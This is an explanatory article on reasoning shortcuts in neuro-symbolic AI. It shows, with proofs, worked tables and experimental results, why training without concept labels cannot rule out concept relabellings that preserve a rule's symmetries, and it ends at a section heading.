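# Why training without concept labels cannot rule out reasoning shortcuts that preserve the symmetries of the rules

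## How a model learns concepts it is never shown

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to discrete facts. In one common design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, a network turns a raw input such as a photograph into a few discrete facts, called concepts, and a fixed rule turns the concepts into an answer. The design uses a network to recognise concepts because nobody can write down which pixels make a pedestrian. It uses a fixed rule for the next step because a traffic rule is easy to write down, and a network that learns from photographs alone may break it.

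During training, developers usually supply the inputs, the correct answers and the rule, and leave the network to work out the concepts that link the inputs to the answers. The network can learn the wrong concepts and still give correct answers.

### From image to answer

The standard example is the addition of two handwritten digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced it together with a programming language, also called DeepProbLog, that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. The input x is a pair of images. A neural network, the concept extractor, assigns each image a probability of being a 0, a 1 and so on up to 9. The concepts c = (c₁, c₂) are the two digits, the rule β adds them, and the task label y is their sum. The model's probability for a given label is

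$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

The extractor supplies p(c | x), and the rule supplies p(y | c), which is 1 if β(c) = y and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all digit combinations that sum to y. Suppose the extractor gives the first image a 0.9 chance of being a 3 and a 0.1 chance of being a 5, and the second image a 0.8 chance of being a 5 and a 0.2 chance of being a 3. Both (3, 5) and (5, 3) sum to 8, so the probability of 8 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

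Training adjusts the network to raise the average logarithm of this probability for the correct sum across the training examples. The rule stays fixed, and the correction passes through it to the extractor. No label identifies the first image as a 3, and the reading (5, 3) counts toward the probability of the correct sum in the same way as (3, 5).

The method works well on this task. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended account of the language, reports that the model got 97.2% of sums right after training on 30,000 pairs, against 93.5% for a plain network without the rule. With only 300 pairs, the model got 67% right and the plain network 24%. The same digit reader was then used in a program for adding longer numbers, which got 93.4% right with no further training. Such reuse is a large part of the method's appeal. Manhaeve and colleagues expected the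 learned network to serve any task that involves digits, but it can do so only if its output "3" stands for the digit three.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The grounding of a concept is the feature of the world that each of its learned values stands for. In digit addition with one network for both images and every sum in the training data, only the correct grounding fits. Only 0 + 0 makes 0, so the network must read zeros correctly; 0 + 1 = 1 then determines how it reads ones, and so on up to 9. With fewer sums in the training data, other groundings can also fit. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) consider a training set of two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right.

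A remapping α describes such a reading in general. For each combination g of true concept values, α(g) is the combination that the model reports. The intended remapping is the identity, α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is a remapping that differs from the identity but satisfies

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every g that occurs in the training data: at least one wrong concept, and the right answer every time. An extractor can also hedge, spreading its probability over several remappings of this sort.

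A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) used this rule in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* to illustrate reasoning shortcuts. "Or" gives the same result in either order, so swapping the two concepts doesn't change the decision. The table compares the correct reading with two shortcuts, giving each reading as (pedestrian, red light), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. One shortcut swaps the concepts, and the other reads both a pedestrian and a red light as a red light.

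| Scene | Correct reading | Concepts exchanged | Both read as red light | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | go |
| Pedestrian only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | stop |
| Red light only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | stop |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | stop |

The table contains every possible scene, so no further driving data of this kind could expose either shortcut.

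The harm comes when somebody reuses the concepts under different rules. For example, an ambulance that uses the extractor may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps into the road where there is no red light, the extractor with the exchanged concepts reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on. The extractor that classifies both as red lights causes the same error. It also fails when a pedestrian crosses at a red light, which the exchanged version happens to get right.

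Shortcuts also cause less obvious problems with explanations and proofs. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, its explanation is "red light". If an engineer proves that the car always stops when its pedestrian concept is on, the proof may actually be about red lights. However, Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that a shortcut does no harm where people want only accurate answers to the original task.

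Real driving data show a similar gap between answers and concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to choose among four actions from dashcam scenes described by 21 yes-or-no concepts. They scored it by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Trained on the actions alone, the model scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. With concept labels added, it scored 68.2 on actions and 60.5 on concepts. An action score of 71 is far from perfect, so some of the concept errors must be ordinary mistakes rather than strict shortcuts. But for certain actions, the model trained without concept labels mapped every true combination of concepts to the same learned combination, which looks much less like ordinary error.

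### What "label-free" means

For a dashcam image, "stop" is a task label and "pedestrian present" is a concept label. Concept labels require someone to look at the image and record what is in it, with 21 labels per scene in the driving data. Most projects do without them. Here, a label-free objective is a training objective that uses no concept labels, though it may still use task labels and rules.

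The phrase has another use, which can cause confusion. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe "label-free concept bottleneck models", in which pretrained language and vision-language models attach names to concepts in place of human annotators. The pretrained models do supply knowledge of what the names mean, along with any mistakes they contain.

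Concept labels can also enter training unnoticed. SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, attracted attention for solving Sudoku puzzles from pictures of the grid, with a reported accuracy of 63.2% on new puzzles. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found that the original code leaked the true digit in each filled cell to the network during training. When they blocked the leak, accuracy fell to 0%. This failure of grounding was not a reasoning shortcut, because SATNet got the answers wrong as well as the digits, and it also had to learn the rules of Sudoku.

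### Assumptions that favour the learner

The formal work on shortcuts assumes conditions that no real project meets. In the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, the task label depends on the input only through the true concepts, exactly as the rule states. Each input determines its concepts, and the rule gives one label for each combination of concepts. The data are assumed to be noiseless and may be infinite. Style, such as handwriting, can vary as long as it does not affect the label.

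Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, also included every combination of concepts in training and still found shortcuts. In their very easy test, a network received the true values of three bits as input and had to say whether the number of ones was odd. It learned to give the right answer while reporting the wrong bits.

These are the right conditions for a claim that something cannot be learned, because blurred images, careless annotators and rules with missing cases would only add further ways to go wrong. If the concepts remain undetermined without these problems, cleaner data and better cameras will not determine them. But the theory usually also allows the extractor to be any function, which permits as many shortcuts as possible, while the architecture of a real network may exclude some of them.

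### Collapse and relabelling

The builders of these systems encountered shortcuts before anyone had a theory of them. In one experiment in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, a network received three images, each of a digit, and the only supervision was that the third digit was the sum of the first two. The network soon read every image as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. In another experiment, a network had to learn to recognise playing cards from the chances of winning a simplified poker game, and four of ten runs failed. Some of these swapped queens and aces, while others read both queens and kings as kings.

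General accounts followed in 2023. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024; first published at a conference in 2023) reported that existing methods tend to satisfy logical constraints vacuously. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) named reasoning shortcuts and proved that the likelihood is highest exactly when the extractor's concepts satisfy the rule on every training example, regardless of what those concepts mean. More recently, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traced shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, and *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) developed this algebraic approach further.

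The poker runs contain two kinds of failure. When the network reads both queens and kings as kings, the failure is a collapse. Different true values end up as the same learned value, and no later step can recover the difference from the concept alone. When the network exchanges queens and aces, the failure is a relabelling. It still tells all four ranks apart, and anyone who knew the mapping could translate its output back. Takemura and colleagues concentrate on one-to-one mappings like this, which they consider the harder case.

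Shortcuts that preserve the symmetries of the rules are harder to rule out than collapses. In a collapse, some values go unused or the network stops distinguishing between different inputs, and a training objective can penalise either without concept labels. In the three-image task, the experimenters added an entropy term, which rewards the network for spreading its answers evenly over the ten digits. The all-zero solution persisted when the term had a low weight, but the network consistently found the correct digits when the weight was high.

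Arithmetic explains that success. If the data cover all the sums up to 9, a single digit reader that satisfies the constraint must read 2 as twice its reading of 1, 3 as three times that reading, and so on up to 9. Nine times the reading of 1 must be a digit, so the reading of 1 is either 0 or 1. The reader therefore either reads every digit as 0, which the entropy term rules out, or reads every digit correctly.

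Other rules also allow relabellings. A symmetry of the rule is a one-to-one relabelling σ of concept values with β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every combination c. Exchanging pedestrians and red lights is one. The misreading of 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 was also one-to-one, but it depended on a tiny training set, and a few more sums would have exposed it. A symmetry holds for every combination, so more examples cannot rule it out. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) calls shortcuts "unremovable" if they survive even a complete set of observations. Complete data also cannot rule out a model that reads pedestrians as red lights and never reports a pedestrian, but this model loses the distinction between the two, which other training objectives can target.

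In a coin experiment, also from the 2019 DeepProbLog study, the only remaining shortcuts were relabellings. Two networks received a picture of two coins, and the task label indicated whether the coins showed the same side. Swapping heads and tails in both networks, or swapping which network reads which coin, leaves the task label unchanged, so four solutions fit equally well. Out of 100 runs without any heads-or-tails labels, 56 found no solution, 11 found the expected one and 33 found one of the others. The expected solution thus made up a quarter of the successful runs, the share a random choice among the four would give. Training again included the entropy term, at a weight of 0.25, but this term could not rule out reversed names because a network that reverses heads and tails spreads its answers exactly as evenly as a correct one.

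## Why a symmetric rule leaves the concepts undetermined

Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" in the output of a trained driving model changes neither its answers nor their probabilities. The same holds for any symmetry of any rule. The short proof also covers many of the extra terms that developers add to a training objective.

### Relabelling leaves every answer unchanged

Let σ be a symmetry of the rule β, so that β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every combination c. Take any concept extractor p(c | x) and build a second one by relabelling its output:

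$$p_\sigma(c \mid x) = p(\sigma^{-1}(c) \mid x).$$

Here σ⁻¹ undoes σ, so the new extractor gives σ(c) whatever probability the old one gave c. The new model's probability for a task label y is the total over all the combinations that produce y:

$$p_\sigma(y \mid x) = \sum_{c:\,\beta(c)=y} p(\sigma^{-1}(c) \mid x).$$

Now re-index the sum by writing c′ for σ⁻¹(c). Because σ preserves the rule, β(c′) = β(σ(c′)) = β(c) = y, so c′ also produces y. Because σ is one-to-one and the number of combinations is finite, each combination that produces y turns up as c′ exactly once. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order:

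$$p_\sigma(y \mid x) = \sum_{c':\,\beta(c')=y} p(c' \mid x) = p(y \mid x).$$

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose that for some image the extractor gives probabilities of 0.7 to (0, 1), 0.1 to (1, 0), 0.15 to (0, 0) and 0.05 to (1, 1). The label 1 then has probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. If σ flips both bits, (1, 0) has probability 0.7 and (0, 1) has 0.1, so the label 1 still has probability 0.8.

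The proof works for any extractor, so at every stage of training the extractor and its relabelled copy give identical label probabilities on each input. They therefore agree on every score computed from those probabilities, including accuracy on a held-out test set. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses the same re-indexing step to prove that averaging a model's output over all the symmetries of the rule preserves its label accuracy.

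In an earlier overview, Marconato and colleagues prove a more general result, that even infinite data cannot identify the extractor if two different combinations of concepts lead to the same label. This also covers asymmetric rules, but it assumes that the extractor can be any function. The symmetry argument requires only that one particular alternative, the relabelled copy, be available, which makes it more useful for real networks, whose architecture excludes many functions.

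### From the labels to the whole objective

Training objectives often contain more than a term for the task labels. The coin and digit experiments in DeepProbLog added an entropy term, for example, and other methods train a second network, a decoder, to redraw the input from the concepts. Write the objective, which training tries to minimise, as

$$J(f, \varphi) = L(f) + \sum_j \lambda_j R_j(f, \varphi),$$

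where f is the extractor, L is the average loss on the task labels, the R terms are the additions with their weights λ, and φ stands for the parameters of any other trained part, such as the decoder. Write σf for the relabelled extractor. The argument then rests on three premises.

1. The rule is invariant under σ: β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every combination c.
2. The model class contains the relabelled extractor: if f is available to training, so is σf.
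3. Every other term depends on the concepts only through quantities that relabelling preserves, or it has free parameters that absorb the relabelling. In symbols, for every f and φ there is a φ′ such that R(σf, φ′) = R(f, φ) for all the added terms at once.

By the proof above, premise 1 gives L(σf) = L(f). Adding premise 3 gives J(σf, φ′) = J(f, φ), so the best loss σf can reach is no worse than the best f can reach. It is also no better, because applying σ enough times brings back the original extractor. So if f is an optimum, σf is too, and premise 2 ensures that training could arrive at it.

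The optima therefore come in whole orbits, where an orbit is a set of groundings that symmetries of the rule map to one another. If the intended grounding is optimal, so is every version of it relabelled by a symmetry σ, and each relabelled version gets the concepts wrong wherever σ changes them.

More data does not help, because each example adds the same amount to the label loss of f and of σf. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues traced shortcuts to four factors: the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the objective and the architecture. The three premises concern the rule, the architecture and the objective, so the argument does not depend on the data.

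Each premise can fail. The first must hold exactly for every rule the developers train on. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf point out that many problems have only approximate symmetries, where a relabelling keeps the answer on most inputs but not all. The relabelled extractor gives wrong answers on the exceptions, so training will penalize it if the sample is large enough to include some.

The second premise explains why digit addition usually works. Addition is symmetric, since 3 + 5 = 5 + 3, but a single digit reader trained on every sum has only one correct solution. The network cannot exchange the two digits because it receives only one image at a time, so it cannot output the second image's digit when given the first. The driving model's network takes in the whole scene, so this obstacle does not apply. Architecture also limits which values can be swapped. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*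 notes that a network shared by several positions can only relabel values the same way at each position, while separate networks can relabel them differently.

Common additions satisfy the third premise, although it sounds the most restrictive. Entropy depends on the probabilities but not their order, so renaming the values doesn't change it. A decoder that receives one number per concept value can permute its input weights to match the new names. A term that compares the output "pedestrian" with a human annotation of pedestrians fails the premise, because it refers to the concept by name.

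### All the groundings of two-bit exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is small enough to check completely. The table lists the four one-to-one groundings that keep every label correct.

| True bits | Correct reading | Both bits flipped | Positions exchanged | Flipped and exchanged | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
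| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In every row, all four readings have the exclusive-or shown in the last column. Flipping both bits preserves the exclusive-or because bits that differ still differ and equal bits stay equal. Exchanging the positions also preserves it, because whether the bits differ does not depend on their order, and so does doing both, since each step preserves it.

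Only four one-to-one groundings keep the labels. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the label 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the label 1. A grounding that keeps the labels can either leave a pair alone or swap its members, which makes two choices for each of the two pairs.

The readings differ in how many bits they get wrong. The flipped reading gets every bit of every image wrong. Exchanging the positions gets both bits right when they are equal and both wrong when they differ, so half of the bits are right if all four combinations are equally common. Flipping and exchanging together also gets half right in that case, but the correct bits are in the images where the two bits differ.

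Marconato and colleagues count 16 groundings, out of 256 possible maps, that always give the right label when the extractor may also merge combinations. One is correct and three are the relabellings in the table, so the other twelve are collapses. They then restrict the extractor to reading each bit only from its own part of the image. Changing either bit always changes the label, so the reading of that bit must change too. Each bit's reading is then either correct or reversed, and reversing only one of them would invert every label. The restriction therefore removes all twelve collapses and both groundings that exchange positions, leaving only the correct reading and the double flip. The double flip remains because an extractor that reads each bit separately can reverse both as easily as it can read both correctly.

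### What decides between equal optima

Marconato and colleagues stress that a model may learn the intended concepts even where the rule allows others. But the objective scores these alternatives equally, so which concepts the model learns depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the optimiser.

In one common case, training is as likely to end in a given grounding as in its relabelled version. Suppose the extractor ends in one output unit for each concept value, and σ only permutes those units. Developers normally draw the initial weights of all such units independently from the same distribution, so a given set of starting weights and its permuted copy are equally probable. The objective has the same value at both starting points and the same shape around them, so a step of gradient descent moves both in the same way, apart from the permutation. If the two runs see the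 same examples in the same order, they remain permuted copies of each other until training ends, so if one ends in some grounding, the other ends in its relabelled version.

So if permutations of this kind connect the whole orbit, each member is equally likely. In an orbit of four, a run that reaches the orbit has a one in four chance of ending at the intended grounding. The starting weights of any added parts that compensate for the relabelling, such as a decoder, must also not favour any labelling. If a single unit gives the probability that a bit is 1, flipping the bit reverses the signs of that unit's weights, and the argument still holds as long as positive and negative starting weights are equally likely.

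Pretraining changes these odds only if it affects how the output units are initialised, for instance by tying them to the words "pedestrian" and "red light". If a network has excellent pretrained features for telling pedestrians from red lights but a freshly initialised output layer, it may separate the two perfectly and still match them to its output units at random.

The DeepProbLog coin runs, whose four solutions are the coin version of the table above, fit this prediction. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf ran a cleaner test with pairs of handwritten digits. The two concepts were whether each digit was odd or even, and the label was their exclusive-or. A single network read each digit separately, so only the correct reading and the double flip were possible. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, 55% settled on the flipped reading. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish an even chance from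 a moderate bias, but they show that the wrong convention is not rare. The models were also about 98% confident in their readings, so high confidence did not indicate that a model had learned the right convention.

### Shortcuts as orbits

The symmetries of a rule form a group, because leaving everything unchanged preserves the rule, and so does undoing a symmetry or applying one symmetry after another. In June 2026, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf used this fact to give a general account of shortcuts. Earlier work had described, for each input, a "confusion set" of concept combinations that the training data cannot distinguish. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf identify this set with an orbit of the group.

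By a standard formula, the size of a combination's orbit is the number of symmetries in the group divided by the number that leave that combination unchanged. In the exclusive-or example there are four symmetries, and two of them, the identity and the exchange of positions, leave (0, 0) unchanged. Its orbit therefore has 4 / 2 = 2 members, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

If a concept value has an orbit of size one, no relabelling can change it, and a developer can work this out from the rule before training. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested this on single digits from 0 to 5. The label 0 stood for the digit 0, the label 1 for either 1 or 2, and the label 2 for 3, 4 or 5, so relabelling can affect every digit except 0. As expected from the orbits, the 20 trained models were reliable on 0 but badly overconfident on the other five digits. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.002 on 0 and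 0.588 on the others.

Their central theorem assumes that the extractor treats the members of an orbit alike, and they write that an extractor which scores them differently breaks the symmetry. That is reasonable when the preference comes from evidence. But in the parity experiment, nearly every model strongly preferred one member, and different seeds led to opposite preferences. A preference that depends on the seed is no evidence about the true concepts. The invariance proof does not need the assumption that the extractor treats the members alike.

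Some shortcuts do not come from a symmetry. For example, a collapse maps different concepts to the same one, whereas every symmetry is one-to-one. A problem without symmetries can still have more than one valid grounding. Takemura and colleagues point out that a permutation may turn one valid grounding into another without preserving all the valid ones, and such a permutation is not a symmetry of the problem.

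An orbit description can miss a sizeable share of the misreadings that still give a correct answer. For *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu trained ten digit readers on the products of random pairs of digits and tested each on 2,000 pairs. The multiplication table as a whole has no relabelling symmetry of this sort, so Xu computed the symmetries separately for each product. In 94 of the 20,000 tests, a model misread a digit and still got the product right. All 94 involved a product of zero, where one correctly read zero makes the other digit irrelevant. In 66 of them, the misreading stayed within the orbit of the true digits, as when a model read 0 × 1 as 0 × 3. The other 28, or about 30%, fell outside it. In most of these, the model read a nonzero digit as zero. A one-to-one relabelling that maps zero to itself cannot also map another digit to zero.

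These were occasional misreadings by networks that mostly read digits correctly, so they are weak evidence of how often a model adopts a wrong grounding wholesale. But they show that a loss can leave concepts uncorrected for reasons other than symmetry. In the same experiment, ten models trained on sums made no misreading that left the sum correct in 20,000 tests, although many sums also allow such errors. To keep a sum correct, a model has to misread both digits so that the errors cancel.

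### The same problem in statistics and philosophy

Statisticians know this problem from mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several groups, such as the heights of men and women when nobody recorded each person's sex. Swapping the names "group 1" and "group 2", along with their parameters, leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a model with K groups has K! equivalent versions of each solution. This is called label switching, a name that *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019) credits to Redner and Walker (1984). Adding a prior that treats the groups alike leaves these versions equivalent, as *label.switching* (2015) explains. This is the statistical counterpart of premise 3.

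The standard response, according to *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026), is to reorder the groups after fitting. People who refit a model many times can also start each fit from an earlier solution, because the usual algorithm depends heavily on its starting values, as *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) explains. Both methods make the names consistent, but neither ensures that they are correct. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) argues more radically that statisticians can estimate the weight of the group with the largest variance from the data, but not the weight of "group 1", and should stop trying to. This works when the numbering is arbitrary, but it helps less when the rules refer to specific concepts by name, as an ambulance's rules refer to pedestrians.

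The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he reinterpreted the sentence "A cat is on a mat". In possible worlds where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. In worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meaning. In all other worlds, they refer to things that make the sentence false. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as the original, and Putnam proved that one can construct such reinterpretations in general. Jody Azzouni concludes that a set of sentences with fixed truth values can do little by itself to fix what the words refer to. Similarly, correct task labels do little by themselves to fix what the concepts stand for.

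David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that the world itself makes some things better candidates for reference than others. Cats form a natural class, unlike "cherries in some worlds, cats in others". A bias toward natural categories might likewise help a model avoid bizarre groundings, but it would not stop the model from swapping pedestrians and red lights, because those categories are equally natural.

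Bas van Fraassen thinks no such metaphysics is necessary, because the paradox disappears once one considers who uses the language and how. People connect the word "pedestrian" to pedestrians by pointing, warning and correcting one another. In training without concept labels, the output called "pedestrian" is used only as an input to the rule, and the output called "red light" has exactly the same role in that rule.

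## Which rules have symmetries and how many groundings they leave

A rule has a symmetry whenever it gives the same answer for two different combinations of concepts, because swapping those two combinations and leaving the rest alone changes no answer. Almost every useful rule therefore has symmetries. The driving rule, for example, gives the same answer for three of its four scenes. A task can leave open anywhere from one grounding to too many to list, depending on the rule's symmetries, which remappings the extractor can learn, and which combinations occur in the training data.

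### Counting with complete data

Suppose the training data contain every combination of concepts and the extractor can be any function. Take a label y that n_y different combinations produce. A grounding keeps this label correct if it maps each of those combinations to one of the same n_y combinations. It can choose separately for each, which makes n_y to the power n_y possibilities. The choices for different labels are independent, so the total number of groundings is

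$$\prod_{y} n_y^{\,n_y}.$$

If the grounding has to be one-to-one, the first combination can go to any of the n_y places, the second to any of the remaining n_y − 1, and so on. The total is then

$$\prod_{y} n_y!$$

Marconato and colleagues derived both formulas in 2023. Each count includes the intended grounding, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the count. With complete data, the second formula also gives the number of symmetries the rule has, since a one-to-one grounding that keeps every label correct is a symmetry by definition.

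In the driving rule, one scene produces "go" and three produce "stop", which leaves 1 × 3³ = 27 groundings, of which 1 × 3! = 6 are one-to-one. For the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd), each of the two labels comes from four combinations. That leaves 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 groundings, of which 4! × 4! = 576 are one-to-one. There are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, ways to map eight combinations to eight combinations, so one map in 256 keeps every label correct.

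Both formulas give 1 only if each label comes from only one combination. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues give the example of the rule 2c₁ + c₂ for two bits, which assigns the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four combinations. But supplying those labels amounts to supplying the concepts in another notation.

The extractor's architecture usually does more to reduce the count. A factorised extractor reads each concept only from its own part of the input, either with a separate network for each part or with one network shared by all parts. The table gives the number of groundings for five rules with complete data, including the intended grounding.

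| Rule | Any extractor | Any one-to-one grounding | Separate networks | One shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or red light | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of two bits | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 576 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of two digits from 0 to 2 | 432 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit of the sum of two digits from 0 to 9 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 4 × 10⁶⁵ | 10 | 2 |

Two digits from 0 to 2 can sum to 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, in 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 ways respectively. The first two entries in that row are therefore 1 × 4 × 27 × 4 × 1 = 432 and 1 × 2 × 6 × 2 × 1 = 24. With separate networks, only the correct reading remains, because 0 + 0 = 0 again fixes the zeros, which in turn fix the other digits.

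The last two columns are hypothetical for the driving rule, because they would require one part of the image to show only pedestrians and another to show only traffic lights. A network that processes the whole scene belongs in the first column. In an intermediate case, each learned concept depends on a single true concept, but the architecture doesn't determine which one. Two groundings of the driving rule then remain, the correct one and the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights.

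All these counts leave out extractors that hedge between several readings, but a count of one still rules out shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues explain that, for probabilistic models such as DeepProbLog, every hedged shortcut is a mixture of definite groundings, so if only the intended grounding fits, there is no other grounding to mix it with.

### Addition that wraps around

Ordinary addition allows a factorised extractor no errors, but addition modulo 10 allows some. Addition modulo m keeps only the remainder after division by m, so 7 + 8 gives 5 modulo 10. A network that read every digit as one too high would have no digit to read 9 as under ordinary addition, but modulo 10 it could read 9 as 0.

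The number of groundings follows from a short argument. Let there be n concepts g₁, …, gₙ, each with a value from 0 to m − 1, and let the label be their sum modulo m. Network i reads the value g as aᵢ(g). Write dᵢ(g) for its error, aᵢ(g) − g modulo m. The labels are all correct exactly when the errors cancel for every combination:

$$d_1(g_1) + d_2(g_2) + \dots + d_n(g_n) \equiv 0 \pmod m.$$

Now change g₁ and hold the other concepts fixed. The other errors stay the same and the total is still 0, so the first error cannot change either. It is a constant, and the same reasoning applies to every other position. Each network therefore adds a fixed number cᵢ to everything it reads, and these numbers satisfy

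$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n \equiv 0 \pmod m.$$

With separate networks, the first n − 1 shifts can each take any of m values and together determine the last one, which leaves mⁿ⁻¹ groundings. With a shared network, all the shifts equal c, so the condition becomes nc ≡ 0 modulo m. The solutions are the multiples of m / gcd(n, m), where gcd(n, m) is the greatest common divisor of n and m. There are gcd(n, m) such multiples between 0 and m − 1, so a shared network leaves gcd(n, m) groundings.

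For two digits modulo 10, the greatest common divisor of 2 and 10 is 2, and the possible shifts are 0 and 5. A network that reads 3 as 8 and 4 as 9 gets 17, which has the same last digit as 3 + 4. Two separate networks have ten options, because the second can cancel any shift made by the first. For example, the first can read every digit as three too high while the second reads every digit as three too low.

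Parity is the case m = 2, where the only possible error is to flip the bit. A shared network that makes this error flips every bit, which preserves parity only if the number of bits is even. So it has two groundings for an even number of bits and only the correct one for an odd number. Separate networks have 2ⁿ⁻¹ groundings for n bits, so adding a bit can remove the ambiguity for a shared network but doubles the number of groundings for separate ones. A shared network that reads decimal digits and is trained only on sums modulo 10 has one grounding if the sums have three terms, two if they have four, five if they have five and ten if they have ten.

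A factorised extractor that fits a modular rule on complete data cannot collapse two values into one. This follows without assuming that its readings are one-to-one. All its shortcuts are symmetries, so an objective that only penalises collapse cannot rule any of them out.

For shared networks in general, the overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a quick test by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. It compares the labels of the combinations in which every concept has the same value, such as (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the rule passes if these labels all differ. The test works because a shared network that reads every 3 as an 8 also reads (3, 3) as (8, 8), and so predicts the wrong label if the two labels differ. Ordinary addition passes, since 3 + 3 and 8 + 8, for example, have different sums, but addition modulo 10 fails because both sums end in 6. For n terms modulo m, the test agrees with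 the formula, since the labels nc mod m all differ exactly when gcd(n, m) = 1.

Passing the test is a guarantee only if the training data contain these repeated combinations. A rule can also fail the test yet have no shortcut on complete data. For example, the rule "the first bit is smaller than the second" fails because it gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same label, but a network that flipped both bits would get (0, 1) wrong.

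### How missing data create symmetries

A grounding only has to preserve the labels of combinations that occur in training, so an extractor that can be any function can read each missing combination in any way. If the data for two-bit parity lack (1, 1), the other three combinations still have two possible readings each, but (1, 1) has four. The number of groundings rises from 16 to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32.

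Gaps can also give a shared network a symmetry that the full rule lacks. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, include a digit-addition task in which each training pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones. Eight sums are enough to show how such a task works:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
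| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

With each sum in both orders, these are 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Suppose a shared network reads 6 as t. To get the even sums right, it must read 0 as 6 − t, 4 as 10 − t, 8 as t + 2 and 2 as 8 − t. All five readings have to be digits from 0 to 9, so t must be a whole number from 1 to 6. Similarly, if the network reads 1 as s, it must read 5 as 6 − s, 9 as 10 − s, 3 as s + 2 and 7 as 8 − s, and s can also be any whole number from 1 to 6. No sum mixes even and odd digits, so t and s are independent and there are 6 × 6 = 36 groundings.

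Only two of the 36 groundings are one-to-one; the other 34 map some different digits to the same value. One of the two is the correct reading (t = 6, s = 1). The other (t = 1, s = 6) adds 5 to every digit modulo 10, as in the modular task. Ordinary addition has no such symmetry, but the shift preserves these eight sums because each pairs a digit below 5 with a digit of 5 or more. The shift raises the first by 5 and lowers the second by 5.

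These numbers match the results of Takemura and colleagues, who used a computer to find 35 shortcuts for the benchmark task, one of them one-to-one. Shortcuts also occur in practice. The DeepProbLog models that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on the task had an F1 score of 94 out of 100 for the sums but only 6 for the digits.

Adding the example 0 + 1 = 1 would remove all 35 incorrect readings. The readings would then have to satisfy (6 − t) + s = 1, or t = s + 5. Since t is at most 6 and s is at least 1, only the correct reading is left. No extra example can do this in the modular task, because the shift by 5 is consistent with all 100 pairs.

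### Swaps, rotations and isolated alternatives

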